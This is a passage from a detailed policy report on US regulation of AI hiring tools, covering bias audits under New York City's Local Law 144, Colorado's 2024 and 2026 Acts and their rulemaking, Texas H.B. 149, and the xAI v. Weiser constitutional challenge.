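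Few employers have visibly complied. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, and outsiders cannot check. Other employers may use no such tool, or may send their notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell from the absence of an audit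 whether an employer has done anything wrong. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The audits that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers may have withheld worse ones. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This could be a rational choice, since Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year and a discrimination suit can cost much more.

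Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an audit reports many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be counted in the 53%. They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratios substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate falls to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. If all 20 were women whom it selected, the ratio rises to 1. On worst-case assumptions of this kind, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

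The law allows test data where an employer has too few real records. At least one auditor used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how a tool treats real applicants.

The city did little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published bias audits in which the responsible city agency had found only one. When they rang the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency.

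The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

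New York's experience is mainly a warning about rules that are easy to avoid and weakly enforced, and a fixed rule need not be either. Colorado's law had a "substantial factor" threshold that was harder to avoid and a much higher maximum penalty per violation. But it also left companies to decide initially whether the law covered them, and deployers had to file their assessments only if the attorney general asked for them.

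### Who controls a borrowed framework

Because the Act referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, legislators did not have to amend the law each time NIST revised the framework, which is useful in a fast-changing field. The reference also gave a federal agency some control over a Colorado statute. NIST answers to the same administration whose Justice Department took part in xAI's lawsuit against the Act. If NIST had removed its guidance on bias, the Act would still have recognised the framework.

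If NIST had weakened its framework, a court could still have found a deployer's risk programme unreasonable even though it matched the new text. The affirmative defence offered less protection against such a change, because complying with the frameworks was one of its conditions. The requirement to follow ISO/IEC 42001 as well would have limited the damage, but an international body controls that standard, and Colorado's voters have no more say over it than over NIST's framework.

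### The Texas defence

Texas has a similar defence in a different kind of law, *H.B. No. 149*, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Baker Botts, the law bans AI that gives people a "social score" that could lead to detrimental treatment, and restricts the use of AI to identify people from publicly available biometric data. It also requires government agencies and health-care providers to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI, but its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context.

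Lawyers describe the Texas defence differently. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, describes it as protecting a company that discovers its own violation, for example through testing or a risk review, and links that protection to substantial compliance with a recognised framework. Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with the NIST framework or another recognised one as a separate ground, which would protect a company even if someone else found the violation. On either account one framework is enough, whereas Colorado joined NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and". An employer that followed only the NIST framework and found a violation through its own review would have had a clearer defence in Texas than in Colorado, if the Texas law applied to its conduct.

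## The constitutional challenge and the disclosure law that followed

The business groups that fought the 2024 Act complained mainly that it was costly and unclear. xAI, which develops the Grok AI models, went further and argued that the US Constitution barred Colorado from imposing such duties. It sued Weiser in Colorado's federal district court on 9 April 2026 (case 1:26-cv-01515). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six claims about free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It asked for an injunction to stop Weiser from enforcing the Act against it.

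The suit fits a wider view that states should impose no duty of this kind. Employers, lenders and landlords who discriminate already break the law, whether or not they use software. On this view, a further duty to prevent unequal results mostly pushes companies to change lawful results. The changes may make a model less accurate, and one state's law may force a developer that sells one model nationwide to make them for every customer.

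### xAI's claims

xAI argued that the Act would force developers to give up the objective pursuit of truth and promote Colorado's opinions on disputed subjects such as racial justice. But the duty of care concerned decisions about people. It did not govern what Grok tells a user about racial justice, although it could have applied if xAI had sold Grok to employers for ranking job applicants.

The Act also had a clause excluding any obligation that adversely affected anyone's rights, including freedom of speech. This gave companies limited protection because the clause did not identify which duties were excluded. A company would have had to refuse to comply and let a court decide. xAI probably had a better argument against the disclosure duties, because a company that rejected the state's idea of discrimination would still have had to describe its product in those terms in its public statement.

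*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) was an obstacle to the commerce claim. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. Like California's law, Colorado's Act treated in-state and out-of-state companies the same.

A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials too much freedom to decide whom to punish. But courts have applied the words "reasonable care" in negligence cases for generations, and they tend to tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law. Because they tolerate less when a law restricts speech, the vagueness claim depended partly on the free speech claim.

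### The Justice Department's equal protection claim

The federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and the court agreed the same day. The government's claim was narrower than xAI's, concerning only equal protection. This is probably because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government an automatic right to join equal protection cases that the US attorney general certifies as important to the public.

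President Trump had already made such lawsuits federal policy. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order criticised Colorado's Act by name and warned that the Act might make AI models produce false results. When it announced its intervention, the Justice Department (2026) quoted an official who made the same complaint. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court to rule in its favour or Congress to act.

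The department challenged two parts of the Act. One was the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact. The department argued in its complaint that AI outputs will inevitably differ between groups, and that the Act made deployers look for these differences and correct them before any court had found them unlawful. Deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this argument, the state would in effect be pressing companies to treat people differently because of their race or sex.

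Weiser has not had to answer this argument in court, because the case stopped before his reply was due on 12 June. The Act's text partly answers it, since the Act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact and set no quota or maximum difference between groups. But the word "unlawful" does not settle the argument, because a company had to act on foreseeable risks before it could be sure what a court would find unlawful.

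A company could often have reduced a disparity without considering anyone's sex or race when it scored them. For example, the CV program's developer could remove the penalty for career breaks for everyone. Adding points to women's scores would take sex into account, and since 1991 federal law has forbidden employers to adjust the results of employment tests by race or sex. The department's argument is more persuasive where the factor behind a gap does predict performance. The employer may then be unsure whether its tool is lawful, and equalizing the results may look safer than defending them.

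Supreme Court decisions partly support each side. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. The city had feared a disparate impact suit, much as the department says deployers would. But in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court upheld disparate impact claims in housing, while warning that they must not lead to quotas. If a court accepted the department's argument in full, its ruling would threaten much older discrimination laws as well as Colorado's.

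The department also challenged the exclusion for systems used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The exclusion covered only the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers, so it was narrower than the "exemption for discriminatory algorithms" that the department's press release described. It also did not affect other laws, so an employer that rejected men to hire more women could still have lost an ordinary discrimination case. Even so, the Act treated the same technique differently depending on its purpose, and the department could argue this without predicting how companies would behave. A court that agreed could have struck out the exclusion and left the duty of care in place.

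### The order of 27 April 2026

Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a stay that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had all accepted. He reasoned that it would harm nobody, save the parties the cost of litigation and serve the public interest. The order's text in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that he approved an agreed pause, not the temporary restraining order some lawyers have called it, and did not consider whether the Act was constitutional.

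The order forbids Weiser to start any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations of the 2024 Act or of any law that replaced it in the same legislative session, which includes the 2026 Act. The order also protects companies other than xAI, although xAI had asked for protection only for itself. It applies to violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Because the protection depends on when the violation occurs, Weiser apparently could not sue a company over such a violation even after that period ends.

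xAI has not yet made that request. It must do so within 28 days after the "final adoption" of the attorney general's rules, and amend its complaint if necessary. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, which would put the deadline at 17 December. However, Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, wrote on 3 December that they were not yet final, so the period may not have begun. The docket up to 16 November contains no ruling on the merits, and its latest entry concerns a lawyer's withdrawal from the case.

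When the 2026 Act replaces the old law, xAI and the department will have less to challenge. The new law omits both provisions that the equal protection claim targets, the duty to prevent disparate impact and the exclusion for diversity. xAI could still challenge the notices and explanations as compelled speech, but that would be harder because courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services.

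### How the 2026 Act differs from the 2024 Act

The 2026 Act requires a company to tell people when it has used software in a decision about them, and gives them some ways to challenge the result. It leaves the prohibition of discrimination to other laws. The Act calls this software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that computes scores, rankings, predictions or similar outputs from personal data for use in decisions about individuals.

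| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one | ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required, except for qualifying small deployers | Not required |
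| Developer's documentation | Uses, limitations, training data, testing and steps against bias | Uses, limitations, categories of training data and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Use and purpose of the system | Use of the system; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons and the system's contribution | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
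| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Protection for companies | Presumption of reasonable care and framework-based defence | 60 days to cure, until 2030 |

The fields covered are nearly the same, but the Colorado General Assembly dropped legal services. The threshold for coverage changed more. The 2024 Act applied if a ranking *could* alter a hiring decision, while the 2026 Act requires the ranking to be more than a trivial factor and to actually affect the outcome. Mayer Brown (2026) described the phrase "materially influence" as a higher bar when the governor's working group proposed it in March. The enacted definition lists ranking and scoring among the ways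 to affect an outcome, so the 2026 Act can still cover ordinary CV-ranking tools.

Colorado's law still covers more than California's rules on automated decisions, which also start to apply on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers a tool only if a business uses its output without human involvement. California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and data, while Colorado has no exemption by size and includes non-profit organisations. A ten-person Colorado firm that avoided some of the 2024 Act's paperwork therefore gets no exemption under the 2026 Act, although the new Act requires much less paperwork.

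Suppose the CV program from the earlier example ranks a woman low because she took three years off to raise children. Under the 2026 Act, the employer must tell her that it uses the program, which it can do with a prominent notice near its application form. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe in plain language the part the program played. It must also explain how she can find out the program's name, version and developer, and what personal data it used. The statute does not repeat the 2024 Act's requirement to give the principal reasons for the decision.

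Her right to correct data will not help, because the record of her career break is accurate and she cannot demand a correction to the score. Human review may help her more. The reviewer must have the authority and training to overturn the decision, look at the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the program. But the employer has to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of applicants may argue that reviewing every rejection would not meet that standard.

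None of these rights would reveal to her that the program ranks women lower than men. Someone would have to compare many applicants' results to discover that, and the 2026 Act does not require companies to do so. But companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied, and some of these records could help her if she sued under employment law.

### Liability under the 2026 Act

The old affirmative defence required a company to find the violation itself and to follow recognised frameworks. The 60-day opportunity to cure in the 2026 Act requires neither. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, he must send the company a notice, and he can sue only if it fails to cure the violation within 60 days. He does not have to offer this chance to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision ends on 1 January 2030, after which he can sue without first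 offering a chance to cure.

The 2026 Act also addresses who pays when an employer using another company's software discriminates, a question the 2024 Act mostly left to other law. Both companies can be liable under state discrimination law, and a court must divide fault between them. If an applicant lost $100,000 and the court assigned 70% of the fault to the employer and 30% to the developer, the developer would normally owe $30,000. Existing law may sometimes let the applicant recover the whole sum from one company, but the 2026 Act does not create that right.

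A developer is liable only if the customer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If an employer uses a hiring tool to choose whom to lay off, the employer alone is normally liable. Neither a developer nor its customer can contract for the other to cover liability for its own discrimination, though either may buy insurance. A large software company therefore cannot use a standard contract to make the employers that buy its product pay for its faults. The ban on such contracts does not protect an employer that misuses a product if the developer supplied the required documentation.

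Compliance with the 2026 Act is no defence under any other law. The 2024 Act's safe harbours did not protect companies from ordinary discrimination suits either. Companies did lose the presumption and the framework-based defence they had in cases brought by the attorney general, but the duty of care ended at the same time, so they no longer need a presumption that they met it.

### The attorney general's rules

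The 2026 Act required the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on explanations, correction and human review, and allowed him to clarify what "materially influence" means. His office took informal comments until 13 July and filed a first draft on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules, numbered 4 CCR 904-6, also implement a separate law on chatbots.

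The August draft offered two tests for deciding when the law covers a tool. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* warned that the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. A second draft, dated 6 October, settled on one test. The state would presume that a score had materially influenced a decision if the score concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it.

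Crenshaw (2026) objected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confused correlation with causation. A careful recruiter may independently reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool, and the statute requires the tool's output to have affected the outcome. The objection is fair but incomplete, because a rejected applicant has no way to prove what influenced a recruiter, while the employer can at least record how the recruiter decided.

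The Chamber also asked that companies get at least twelve months to comply after the final rules were published or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. Weiser's office had offered only a statement that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use his discretion while companies adapted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement does not bind future decisions. In practice, the court's stay already gives companies more protection than the statement does, although nobody knows how long the stay will last. Crenshaw also complained that the office had not estimated the cost of compliance. The office had said on its web page that anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the draft's publication.

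The October draft also required deployers to name their data sources, including specific data brokers, courts, schools and social media companies, and to give people their scores. The Chamber wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources, and argued that applicants could use their scores to figure out how a model works. But the statute lists "types, categories, and sources of personal data", and an applicant who learns only that an error came from "a data broker" does not know which one to ask for a correction.

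At the public hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups raised concerns about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing law, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wanted stronger rules. They welcomed the draft as a step forward but argued that deployers could use several of its provisions to escape their responsibilities to consumers.

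The adopted rules kept a presumption but changed what triggers it. As Staney quotes them, the state presumes that a rank, score or recommendation about a person materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. A decision that went against the score also counts as evidence. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, reviews their work and also sees their scores can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review. A manager can't rebut it after hiring the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

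The 2024 Act's presumption helped a company show that it had been careful. The new presumption works against the company, but only on whether the law covers the tool, not on whether the employer discriminated.

The adopted rules also give an employer 15 days to answer a request for more information about a covered tool. If a rejected applicant asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and the reviewer may not use AI to help.
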